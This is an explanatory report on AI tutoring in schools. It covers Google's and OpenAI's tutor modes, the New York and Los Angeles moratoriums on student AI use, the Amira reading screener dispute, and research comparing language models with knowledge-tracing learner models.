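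*Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026) announced that Google is bringing a version of this to ordinary classes through activities in Google Classroom, its software for setting and collecting schoolwork. Teachers select the materials that the AI should use in these activities. Retrieval can align answers more closely with the syllabus, and workshop participants had found this alignment lacking in both human and AI tutors. However, the retrieved materials add information only about the course, not about the student.

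A tutor mode lets students turn on some or all of these methods with a button. Google launched Guided Learning in August 2025, a week after OpenAI's study mode. It asks questions, breaks problems into steps and can add diagrams, videos and quizzes. Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, writes that Google found better instructions alone "wasn't enough", so it built LearnLM's abilities into the main model. Anthropic has added a similar feature to Claude (Engadget, *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students*). In November 2026, Google began adding Guided Learning to Google Classroom worldwide for schools that had already enabled Gemini, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*. Meltzer reports that it will become the default chatbot in Classroom.

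### Memory and switching

None of these methods creates a learner model. Study mode can use earlier chats to adjust its explanations, but only "if memory is on", according to *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available*, a guide from California State University, Northridge. When study mode launched, OpenAI was still exploring how to track a student's progress across conversations. LearnLM received no information about past sessions in the British trial, which Google and the tutoring company Eedi describe in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). One supervising tutor noticed that LearnLM could not greet a returning student.

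Google has since moved partway towards keeping a record. Mennuti promises teachers information about how each student is interacting with the class material. Gemini can also use assignments and grades from Google Classroom to analyse progress, but this is only available to users over 18, which in most schools means the staff. Mennuti does not describe estimates of separate skills.

The more immediate weakness is that students can turn study mode off in the middle of a conversation, which OpenAI advertises as a benefit. One of its product staff told Education Week (2025) that the company wants the experience to be "learner-led". OpenAI designed the mode for college students, but high school students can use it too.

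Guided Learning, a mode in the school version of Gemini, had the same gap. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) could return to the ordinary chatbot at any time. Guided Learning also completed worksheets and wrote whole essays when they asked, so even a student who stays in the mode can avoid the work. A teacher can set up a "Gem", a version of Gemini with the teacher's own instructions, but in January 2026 no setting could make students use it.

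In June 2026 Google announced a control that lets teachers lock students into Guided Learning during a lesson. It requires a paid version of Google's school software, and the teacher and every student must have a Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's operating system. It applies only in class, but much of the concern is about homework, which students can do on their own phones.

In their discussion of the 2025 arena, Google's researchers offer a plausible reason why students might leave. They argue that a human teacher's questioning relies partly on trust and respect. Students tend to treat an AI system as a service, so they may be less willing to answer a long series of questions when a shortcut is available. Better training can improve the system's questions but may not make students willing to answer them.

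### Whether a tuned model is still general-purpose

Both versions of Google's LearnLM began as a general Gemini model, to which Google added teaching data. Google calls LearnLM "our purpose-built model for learning" on its product page. *Gemini's Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*, in the trade magazine Tech & Learning, goes further and describes it as "built from the ground up with teaching in mind", which the technical reports do not support. Jurenka and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their ultimate goal might be to make future versions of Gemini teach well, without a separate teaching model. By 2025 Google was advising anyone who wanted to repeat the British trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

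Gemini is still general-purpose, since the network that asks a student about brackets also writes computer code. But Google has now designed part of its training for teaching, which weakens two of the objections that Hooshyar and colleagues raise. Educators took part in the design through workshops, example conversations and evaluations, although Google decided how to use their contributions. Google has also trained the model on tutoring, not only on general text. These changes don't address the objection that Gemini lacks a learner model.

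Much of the disagreement over the term "general-purpose" arises because it can describe either the network or the product around it. Plain Gemini, Guided Learning and a hybrid tutor that uses Gemini for conversation could all run on the same network and still behave differently. A school can therefore learn little about students who use plain Gemini from a good result for Guided Learning, and a bad result for a plain chatbot is weak evidence against a hybrid.

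## The case for pausing student use of AI

Parent groups and a number of education researchers want schools to keep AI away from young students until the public has decided on what terms to allow it. They treat the difference between a chatbot and a purpose-built tutor as secondary. Google's researchers and the people who build tutoring systems, by contrast, assume that some AI should teach children, though they disagree about which kind.

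*Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), a statement from the American child advocacy group Fairplay and its allies, asks for a five-year pause on generative AI for students through high school. Its examples of products in schools include ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as Khanmigo and Amira, a program that listens to young children read aloud. Its five authors include Faith Boninger, an education researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Kelly Clancy, who founded the New York group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces.

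Boninger had made a similar case two years earlier in *Time for a pause* (Williamson, Molnar and Boninger, 2024), which urged schools to stop adopting AI applications until lawmakers had set up public oversight. Read literally, that includes classic tutors and knowledge tracing. Molnar told CU Boulder (2024) that there was "no way to independently evaluate the claims being made" by companies.

### Who has to prove what

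The Fairplay statement relies on the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a possibly harmful product. It also criticizes companies for selling AI to schools on its "potential", which by definition nobody has yet demonstrated.

This rule is reasonable when students already have something that works and the harm would be hard to undo, but weaker when they have little to lose. If a chatbot can raise mathematics scores, as in the Sierra Leone trial, students would miss those gains during a five-year delay. Students in New York, who have teachers, would probably lose less than students in places with few teachers.

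The conditions for ending the pause are also very strict. Products would have to "demonstrate absolute safety", which no textbook or human tutor could do, and improve learning without doing students' thinking for them. The statement calls for independent audits of whether products work, but auditors can't measure learning unless some students use the products.

### Learning, relationships and data

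The campaigners' main claim about learning is that AI takes over the effort that builds a skill. In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, a petition to New York's mayor that Clancy also signed, Haimson cites an MIT team that recorded less brain activity in students who wrote an essay with AI. This finding does not support the petition's further claim that AI use "rewires your brain", because lower activity during a task may only mean that the task was easier. That is still a fair worry if the task was supposed to be hard.

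In its statement, Fairplay says that students who study with chatbots do worse on tests, even when developers have programmed the chatbot to withhold answers. This is too strong as a general claim, since Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports mixed research, with some studies finding that personalised tutors improve learning.

Another objection is that children learn through relationships with people. The statement argues that "personalised" software reduces a child to a numerical profile and pushes aside what a teacher knows about that child. The campaigners direct this criticism at generative AI, but it fits a learner model, which holds a probability for each skill, much better than it fits a chatbot. They therefore distrust the feature that Hooshyar and colleagues most want to add.

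The petition argues that most AI programs collect students' information to improve commercial products, and that this breaks New York law. Parents also object to how officials made decisions. Leonie Haimson, who wrote the petition, told Fortune (2026) that the city's education department refused to give its own AI working group a list of the AI products in schools, citing confidentiality agreements with the companies.

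Schools Beyond Screens, the main group in Los Angeles, makes the same complaint about power. It has grown since last year from fewer than a dozen parents to thousands of parents and teachers across the country, according to Axios' *Classrooms lean into analog learning in the AI era* (2026). Its founder, Lila Byock, told K-12 Dive that the new restrictions showed people could "reclaim US public schools from corporate influence". A better-designed AI tutor would not resolve this objection if a company still controlled it and parents had no say.

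### New York's one-year moratorium

New York City blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 but had dropped the ban by May, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In March 2026, the district proposed a traffic-light system that rated most student use yellow, leaving the decision to teachers. The draft drew about 6,500 public comments, and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels conceded that it had "missed the mark".

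On 2 September the city announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from 2-K, its program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) puts the number of students affected at nearly 600,000, two-thirds of the total. The policy leaves room for some uses:

- **Disability and language.** Students with disabilities keep their assistive technology, and they and English learners keep other tools they need to take part in lessons.
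- **Career courses.** High school students may use AI under a teacher's supervision in courses such as computer science.
- **Pilots.** Up to 50,000 high school students may try one of five approved products, in no more than five classes per school. Edia, which coaches students through mathematics step by step, has a limit of 20 minutes a week and may not be used for homework.

Companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, are banned in every grade. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons and handle paperwork. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, they may not use it for grading, for monitoring behaviour, or for decisions about placement, promotion or graduation. The district also stopped individual screen use up to second grade and recommended daily limits of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8.

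Officials gave reasons similar to the campaigners'. The district says that generative AI can be inaccurate or biased, can help students skip the thinking they need to do, and can interfere with human contact in the early grades. Mayor Zohran Mamdani focused on AI companies' motives, saying that they exist "to produce a profit", whereas "our purpose is our students" (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*).

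Many of the campaigners wanted more. Clancy complained that schools could easily ignore recommended screen limits and that the pilots made high school students "guinea pigs for big tech". Fairplay's David Monahan told Fortune (2026) that the city needed two years to write a policy democratically. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, wanted the district to demand safeguards from companies before buying from them, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026).

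A coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts will assess the moratorium and report in April 2027. It will have trouble measuring the pause's effects because city officials admit they have little hard data on how much AI schools used beforehand, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). The rule also began in all the lower grades at once, so the city has no similar group of students for comparison, as it would if some schools had paused a year before others. The pilots may produce some evidence, but only about teenagers.

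### Los Angeles blocks generative AI at every age

Los Angeles announced its restriction on the same day. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. The district now blocks generative AI on its own laptops and tablets for all of its roughly 378,000 students during the 2026–27 school year. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the news surprised parents and even members of the school board. They heard it at the first meeting of a committee the board had set up to recommend an AI policy.

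The district gave brief reasons. Its chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, called AI "an emerging technology" and said the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the centre of its decisions. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive the restriction would stay in place while the district reviewed teaching uses and safeguards.

Students can still use AI for schoolwork on their own devices if they don't sign in with a district account. Many probably will, as most teenagers who ran into a school block did in Common Sense Media's survey. The restriction therefore limits AI use more in lessons than in homework.

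The idea is spreading. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios.

### Where the rules draw the line

New York's restriction applies to generative AI in both general-purpose models and purpose-built tools. A classic tutoring program contains no generative AI, so only the screen-time limits apply to it. A hybrid tutor falls under the moratorium because it includes a language model, so the district would have to switch off the model or drop the product. Officials said they would do one or the other with about 38 programs, but did not publish the list when they announced the policy.

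The high school rules do take purpose into account. *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) reports that the district says it chose pilot products partly because they leave the thinking to the student, and that it has blocked ChatGPT and Claude in every grade. In Los Angeles, filtering software blocks any site or app that it classifies as an AI tool, so students' access depends on how the filter labels each product.

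Even generative AI is hard to separate from other software. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford, says the technology is now in presentation software, translation apps and the predictive text in messages. Lee expects "weird, unexpected edge cases". Clancy called it "a lazy argument" to conclude that schools therefore shouldn't try to restrict it, and thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Both may be right, since a district can block chatbots that write essays without settling every edge case.

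Some supporters of a slowdown think the kind of tool matters. Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026) separates "narrow" AI, built on vetted content and used within good teaching, from "wide" use of general chatbots, and finds most of the risk in wide use. It also warns that narrow tools can disappoint. Estonia gave students in grades 11 and 12 a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had adapted with local education experts to support reasoning. After a year, 73.4% of teachers agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. Students gave the tool a net promoter score of −27.5, meaning that far more of them were unwilling to recommend it than were enthusiastic about it.

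These are opinions, not test results, and the students may also have used ordinary chatbots for the work their teachers had in mind. The Estonian tool is a tuned general model, so its reception is weak evidence about tutors with a learner model.

### The cost of a blanket ban

Opponents argue that the bans take useful tools from the children who most need them. Jean-Claude Brizard, who leads the education non-profit Digital Promise, told Klein that better-off children in New York will learn to use AI at home while "the poor kids" will suffer. Fairplay draws the opposite conclusion from the same concern, predicting that poor schools will rely on AI tutors while rich ones keep human teachers. The effect of a ban on poorer students depends largely on how schools use the time and money it saves. It helps these students if they get more teaching in place of the software, and may hurt them if they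 get nothing.

Amira is the hardest case for supporters of a blanket ban because it was built specifically for a job that general chatbots were not designed to do. The software listens to five- and six-year-olds read aloud and detects hesitations, substituted words and errors in sounding out. New Mexico, whose fourth graders have the lowest reading scores in the United States, adopted it in 2025 and required schools to test children with it three times a year from kindergarten to second grade.

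Casap, a former Google executive, gives the fullest defence in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, arguing that a reading screener has landed "in the same bucket as ChatGPT" and that New York's policy doesn't target it. But a New York official listed Amira among the products the policy would affect. Part of the disagreement may be over what Amira is. Casap writes only about its screener, whereas Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026) describes an animated character that teaches children to read. New York's definition of generative AI would seem to cover a character that makes up its replies but not a screener that only detects errors.

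The main evidence for the screener comes from New Mexico's education department. Amira flagged 16.7% of first graders as showing signs of dyslexia, close to national estimates, while the previous computer test had flagged up to 45%. Casap concludes that the technology is working. The figures do suggest that the old test flagged far too many children. If 150 of every 1,000 children have dyslexia, a test that flags 450 is wrong about at least 300 of them.

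The figures don't show that Amira flags the right children. Its 167 flags could include 140 of the 150 children with dyslexia, or only 50 of them, with the same total. To find out, the state would have to give full assessments to a sample of children, including some it did not flag. The settled science of reading, which Casap also cites, supports teaching phonics but did not test Amira.

Casap accepts that speech recognition sometimes misjudges children with accents or speech differences, and says that companies should test for this and publish the results. Even if a tool flags a realistic share of children overall, it could flag too many of those who speak Spanish at home and too few of the others.

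Critics object mainly to the recordings. Parents feared that the company was using children's voices to train commercial products, and Santa Fe and Los Alamos refused to use the screener although the state required it. Thirty-five state lawmakers asked for safeguards and raised concerns about model drift, a change in how software performs over time, which could make a child's autumn and spring scores hard to compare. The company disputes both concerns, according to Willis (2026) in *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers*. The state denies that the recordings are biometric voiceprints, which could identify a child. The parents' objection doesn't depend on that point or on proof of a leak, because they are asking who agreed to collecting the recordings.

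Districts can address complaints about recordings without a ban, but not objections to AI itself. Las Cruces deleted its recordings. *Amid parent backlash, APS keeps AI reading program with changes* (KUNM, 2026) reports that Albuquerque kept Amira but cut back on recording and deleted more data. The state now lets districts opt out. These steps will not satisfy parents who object to screen time. *Baltimore County schools phase out AI reading bot* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the county is phasing out Amira amid calls for less screen time, although the program was once credited with raising test scores there.

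New Mexico has since proposed a privacy rule for student data. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*, reports that the rule would still allow companies to do some AI training and would not apply to existing contracts. It may therefore change little for the children whose voices started the dispute.

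## Whether a language model can tell what a student knows and adapt to it

Campaigners for a pause distrust software that builds up a record of a child, but researchers who build tutoring systems think the lack of such a record is a chatbot's main weakness. How much this lack matters depends on whether a language model can work out what a student knows from past answers and adapt its teaching accordingly.

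### How a learner model updates its estimate

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s, assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it. The program can't observe this directly, so it stores a probability, p, that the student has the skill and updates p after every answer. Suppose p starts at 0.30 for "multiply out a bracket". A student who has the skill slips and answers incorrectly 10% of the time (s = 0.10), and a student who lacks it guesses correctly 20% of the time (g = 0.20). At each attempt, a student who lacks the skill has a 15% chance of learning it (t = 0.15).

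The program first uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely mastery is in light of the answer:

after a right answer: q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after a wrong answer: q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill during the attempt:

new p = q + (1 − q)t

The student can get the first bracket problem right by having the skill and not slipping, which has probability 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, or by lacking the skill and guessing correctly, which has probability 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The total is 0.41, so after a right answer q is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. Adding the chance of learning gives 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.15, or about 0.71.

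On the next problem the student incorrectly writes 6x + 4 − 2 = 16. The probability that the student has the skill but slips is 0.71 × 0.10 = 0.071, and the probability that the student lacks the skill and answers wrong is 0.29 × 0.80 = 0.232. That makes q about 0.23, and allowing for learning brings the new estimate to about 0.35. If the tutor keeps students on a skill until the estimate reaches 95%, this student needs three right answers in a row, which would raise the estimate to 0.75, 0.94 and then 0.99.

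The same numbers can be used to predict the student's next answer. If the estimated probability of mastery is 0.35, the chance that the answer is right is 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.20, or roughly 44%. Researchers cannot observe mastery directly, so they usually test learner models on forecasts like this one. No method can forecast perfectly, because students slip and guess. With these values, even someone who knew for certain that the student had the skill would mispredict about one answer in ten.

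Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the formula with a neural network. After each answer a student gives, the network updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and uses it to compute the student's probability of success on every skill. It learns how each result should change the list by training on thousands of students' answers, without anyone setting values for slipping or guessing. A right answer on brackets can therefore also raise the estimate for solving equations. Karbasi (2026), in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring*, argues that the links these networks learn between exercises resemble prerequisites more than general associations. *RegKT* (2025) points out that this flexibility makes the network harder to interpret.

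Both methods use little information: the skill, whether the answer was right, and in some versions the time taken or the hints used. *StudentSim* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that no method in this family takes in what a tutor tells the student in words. If a student writes 6x + 4 − 2 = 16, such a program receives only "bracket, wrong". A language model can read the line itself, so one might expect it to do better.

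### Predicting a student's next answer

In their December 2025 comparison, Hooshyar and colleagues used records from ASSISTments, an online platform for school mathematics in the United States. The cleaned data contained 450,146 answers from 7,981 students on 149 skills. They trained a deep knowledge-tracing network on most of the students and tested it on 724 others. The network used each student's earlier results to predict whether their next answer would be right.

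They gave the same task to Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta with 8 billion adjustable numbers. They tested it once with a prompt alone and once after fine-tuning (further training) on the same student records. They read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "1" (right) and "0" (wrong) instead of asking it for a percentage.

The main measure was again AUC, which shows how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. Guessing scores 0.5.

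| | Deep knowledge tracing | Llama 3 8B, prompt only | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 64% | 72% |
| Share of wrong answers predicted | 64% | 20% | 64% |
| Updates in the wrong direction | 41% | 50% | 45% |
| Training time | 51 seconds | none | 198 hours |

With only a prompt, Llama predicted far too often that students would answer correctly. It predicted 95% of the right answers but only a fifth of the wrong ones, so a tutor relying on it would have missed most of the times a student needed help. After fine-tuning, it predicted as many of the wrong answers as the knowledge-tracing network and came within three percentage points of the network's overall accuracy.

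Llama with a prompt alone moved its estimates in the wrong direction half the time, such as down after a right answer, which is no better than chance. But the knowledge-tracing network did so 41% of the time, so the researchers' description of its updates as stable and coherent is generous. The measure may also count some reasonable updates as errors. With the Bayesian values above, the estimate for a student at 0.10 rises to 0.16 after a wrong answer, because the chance that the student learned from the attempt outweighs the small drop for the wrong answer.

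The knowledge-tracing network had its clearest advantage with students who rarely switched between right and wrong answers. Early in these students' records, the network mispredicted 30% of answers and the fine-tuned Llama 36%. Late in the records, the network's error rate fell to 12%, while both versions of Llama were at 25%. The network therefore made better use of evidence as it built up. In one student's record, the fine-tuned model's estimate for multiplying and dividing integers dropped to 50% after the second of three right answers and then jumped to 85%.

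The 198 hours of training ran on two Nvidia H100 processors, while the knowledge-tracing network could be trained in about 18 minutes without a graphics processor. But a developer would run the longer training only occasionally, and a company that already runs large models might not mind it.

A more serious limitation is that Llama's prompt did not include the text of the questions. It listed an item label such as "Quiz 3948", the name of the skill, and whether the student had answered correctly. The researchers left out the text to isolate the ability to follow a sequence of results, but this removed the language model's main advantage. They acknowledge that Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 and another large model could match deep knowledge tracing on single predictions when the prompt contained rich text.

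### Eedi's comparison, with the questions included

In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues at Eedi, the tutoring company that ran the British LearnLM trial with Google, gave language models the text of multiple-choice mathematics questions. The task was again to predict whether a student would answer correctly. The specialised models trained on 512,000 answers from 12,800 students. Most of the models then made predictions for 1,600 other students, after seeing each student's first ten answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made predictions for only 200 because of the company's daily limits on requests.

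Students got 66.5% of the test questions right, so a program that predicted "right" every time would be 66.5% accurate. The three knowledge-tracing models were between 71.8% and 72.8% accurate. Gemini was 66.5% accurate, the same as always predicting "right", and Qwen 2.5 7B (64.6%) and GPT-4o mini (58.6%) were less accurate. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 71.0% after fine-tuning on student answers, higher than every larger language model tested.

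The best specialised model, SemKT, uses a small version of the language model Qwen 3 to convert the text of each question, its explanation and its common misconceptions into lists of numbers. The software does this once and stores the results. A separate network, about eight hundred times smaller than that version of Qwen, then predicts the student's answers. Bhattacharyya and Mitton, in *We Benchmarked LLMs Against Purpose-Built Models. It Wasn't Close*, call SemKT "LLM KT", which could easily lead a buyer to think that the language model makes the predictions.

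Using the text of the questions improved predictions very little. SemKT beat the next best model, which used only question numbers, by 0.1 percentage points, or about 64 predictions out of 64,000. Karbasi also found that starting a knowledge-tracing network with information about the questions' meaning did not reliably improve it. Using the text to sort questions into new skill groups helped on two ASSISTments datasets and hurt on a third.

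Eedi sells a learning platform and calls SemKT its "flagship model", so it has a commercial reason to favour specialised models. The cost difference is large as a ratio but small per student. The researchers calculate that the specialised models are at least 600 times cheaper to run, at under $2 a year for 100,000 students with 40 predictions each. GPT-4o mini would cost $2,322 for the same work, or about two cents per student. Making a hundred times as many predictions with it would cost about $2.30 per student, which could matter to a large, poor school system but would be affordable elsewhere.

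The specialised models had also trained on other students' answers to the same questions, so they could learn which questions were hard, whereas the prompted models had to estimate difficulty from the wording. Part of the gap therefore probably reflects knowledge of the questions rather than of the student, which is the weakness that Cui and colleagues found in knowledge tracing generally.

*HISE-KT* (2025) supports this explanation. It gave a language model structured information about how other students had answered related questions. Without fine-tuning, the system beat deep knowledge-tracing methods on four datasets, with AUC 2% to 16% higher. Data about students seems to be what a bare chatbot lacks, and a language model can predict well once other software supplies it. But a system that finds and organises that data for each prediction is a purpose-built tool.

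### Whether the advice changes with the student

An accurate estimate of what a student knows helps the student only if the tutor acts on it. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tried to measure whether language models do this, using 75 short scenarios from Lynnette, a tutoring system for solving equations such as 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16. The scenarios came from ten children who practised algebra while a parent helped, and the models had to suggest messages that the parent could send.

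The full prompt included the student's correct steps, the student's wrong steps, Lynnette's suggested next step, the skills involved and any hints on the screen. Each scenario also had five other versions, each missing one of these items. Three models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o) responded to all six versions, producing 1,350 replies. If a model adapts to a student's mistakes, its advice should change when those mistakes are removed from the prompt.

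The researchers measured change by converting each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the distance between replies. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing item showed a statistically significant change. Llama 3 70B gave different advice when the prompt left out the student's wrong steps (p = 0.035). If the tests are independent, 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold have a roughly even chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Borchers and Shou conclude that even the best model only marginally matched the adaptivity of a tutoring system.

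Their test was probably too strict to support that conclusion. As the paper describes it, the researchers compared replies to the same scenario with randomly shuffled pairs of replies, nearly all of which would come from different scenarios. So a reply counted as changed only if removing an item altered it more than switching to another student's situation would. A model could stop mentioning the bracket error and its reply could still count as unchanged. The prompt also contained overlapping information. For example, the suggested next step often reveals which skill is involved, so removing the skill's name needn't change good advice.

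When a child was stuck on 4x − 2 = 6, Llama 3 8B suggested asking what the child thought the next step was, a question that would suit almost any equation. GPT-4o mentioned cancelling the constant. An automatic grader trained on good tutoring practice gave Llama 3 8B 68% for its responses to errors, compared with 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama 3 70B. The margins of error overlap, but the example shows how generic advice can earn a good rating without using anything about the student.

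Borchers and Shou found no significant adaptation in Llama 3 8B, only higher ratings for teaching quality. Hooshyar and colleagues later chose the model to compare with knowledge tracing, partly because, they wrote, earlier work including Borchers and Shou's study had found that it adapted comparatively well. The model may have been a weak candidate for that comparison.

Adaptation can also fade during a conversation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, the October 2026 review of 88 studies, cites work on Spanish tutoring in which researchers told models to write for learners at a particular level. The models drifted from that level as the conversations went on.

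### Models that play the student

If a language model understood how a typical fourth grader thinks, it should be able to answer a test the way that student would. This matters to developers, who use simulated students to train and test tutors before real students see them. For LearnLM-Tutor, for example, Google had a model play both tutor and student in a tutoring conversation.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test that the US government gives to samples of students. They placed the models on the same ability scale as real students in grades 4, 8 and 12. When the prompt didn't specify a grade, strong models outperformed the average student in every grade. Telling a model to answer like a fourth grader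 changed its score, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across both subjects and all three grades.

Kochmar told Education Week that the models are strongly primed to answer correctly, so it is hard to make them fail and harder to make them fail in a particular pattern. *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students* (Sparks, 2025) reports that a model could be made to give a more realistic number of wrong answers without making the mistakes that children make. Two students who both score 60% need different help if one misunderstands brackets and the other makes scattered slips.

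Imitating individual students is even harder. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 online conversations between human tutors and middle school students on Eedi. At each point in a conversation, a model had to write what the student would say next. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 produced the same error in only 2% to 3% of cases, even when the prompt included a personality profile drawn from the whole conversation. GPT-5 mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers, did so in 1% of cases. Small Llama models that the researchers fine-tuned on real conversations did so in 5% to 8%.

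Matching the exact error is a demanding standard, since the same student might make a different mistake on another day. The prompted models were also slightly better than the fine-tuned ones at predicting whether the student's reply would be correct. Still, training a tutor on simulated students probably exposes it to few of the errors that real students make in a classroom.

Some developers now control simulated students from outside the language model. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) starts from an explicit profile of what the student has mastered, so that the student's mistakes aren't left to the language model.

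### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used models that were small, cheap or old. Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, and Eedi tested the budget versions of Gemini and GPT-4o. A company selling a chatbot to schools in late 2026 can use far stronger models. General ability has improved so quickly that a 2024 model's failure is, by itself, weak evidence that a current model would fail.

Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this objection in *FoundationalASSIST* by giving four open models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, the full question, the student's actual answers, any hints and a history of at least 50 problems. The models still predicted only 52% to 56% of results correctly, while always predicting "right" would have scored 51%. Their AUC was between 0.51 and 0.56.

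Those scores are not comparable with the 0.83 for deep knowledge tracing. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each student, so a model could gain little by predicting that strong students usually succeed. They did not run a knowledge-tracing program on the same sample, so it is unclear how well one would have done. A right answer also counted as wrong if the student had asked for a hint, so the task was partly to predict who asks for help.

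Two other results don't depend on that comparison. The models predicted right and wrong answers no better with 400 earlier answers than with 50. Most of them also overestimated how often students would answer correctly. Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 85% of students' right answers but only 13% of their wrong ones, and a smaller Llama model showed much the same pattern in the Hooshyar comparison.

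Worden and colleagues also asked the models to predict students' exact answers. One problem was to find how many batches of spice mix a cook can make from 9 cups of chili powder if each batch needs ¾ of a cup. The answer is 12, but one student multiplied 9 by 3, ignoring the denominator, and wrote 27. When a student's answer was wrong, the models predicted the exact answer only 4% to 14% of the time. They were better at predicting the mistakes of students in general. The best model picked the most popular wrong option on 48% of multiple-choice problems, compared with 36% for guessing. Language models have evidently learned something about common misconceptions, as one would expect from their training on text about teaching, but they have trouble telling which student holds which one.

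Choosing the next question also requires judging which questions are diagnostic, meaning that students who understand the topic get them right and the others get them wrong. When Worden and colleagues asked four models which of two problems better separated strong students from weak ones, all four did worse than random guessing, with 31% to 47% correct. The researchers suspect that the models mistook difficulty for diagnostic value, although a problem that almost everyone gets wrong tells a tutor little about any one student.

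Reasoning before answering seems to improve predictions only slightly. In the tests by Worden and colleagues, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reasons first predicted 55.8% of results correctly, compared with 54.0% for the version that doesn't. In a preliminary study, Karbasi prompted a language model to write out its reasoning along with each prediction, and the predictions were better than chance.

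*Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) tested other parts of tutoring in four newer commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant. Each model was given conversations in which a student had made a mistake. An automatic grader judged that the models recognised the mistake in 92% to 100% of cases, identified where it was in 73% to 78%, and gave the student a clear next step in only 47% to 64%. With the bracket error, models performing at these rates would nearly always notice a mistake, usually point to the 4, and tell the student what to do next about half the time. The exact figures are uncertain because the grading was automatic.

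*TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using cases based on research papers. It measures how well they support students with challenging behaviour, which differs from working out what a student knows about algebra.

The objection is partly right. Newer models read a single piece of work well, and the older experiments can't show that newer models would fail to use a good description of a student. But neither newer test was designed to measure how well a model tracks a student's knowledge over weeks of answers, and the larger models that Worden and colleagues tested on prediction barely beat a trivial rule. A company that says its latest chatbot tracks what students know should be able to show how well it predicts their next answers.

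### Letting the learner model choose and the language model talk

Knowledge tracing keeps a record of the student but can't read their working. Language models can, but they make poor use of a long record. Hooshyar and colleagues therefore propose combining the two, and many critics of chatbots in schools also favour this.

With the bracket error, the tutoring system would still diagnose the mistake, lower the estimate, and choose both the hint and the next problem. It would then instruct the language model to ask about 3 × 4 without giving the corrected line. If the student asked why the 4 matters, the language model could explain with an example of three bags that each hold two apples and four pears. The student's next answer would go back to the learner model, which would update the estimate again.

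Developers can divide the work in other ways. In the simplest version, the software adds its current estimates of what the student knows to the language model's prompt and leaves the teaching decisions to the model. Hooshyar and colleagues compare this to retrieval, except that the prompt receives the student's record instead of course material. They also describe systems that feed the internal numbers of a knowledge-tracing network directly into a language model.

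The simple version works only if the language model acts on what it receives. Borchers and Shou's prompts already contained a tutoring system's record of the student, and most of the replies showed no measurable response to any part of it. Their test was too strict to prove that the models ignored the record, but a developer can't assume that they used it. It is safer to let the rules choose the next problem and the kind of help. Then, if the diagnosis is good, the worst the language model can do is word a hint badly. But someone has to write those rules, which brings back some of the cost that developers hoped to avoid by using a general model.

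Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, used a separate program to choose which teaching instructions the language model should follow. The program bases its choice on 14 features of the conversation, such as how well the student seems to understand. The researchers trained it in a simulation and then tested it with 359 high school students. In longer conversations, students finished in about three fewer turns with no loss of teaching quality.

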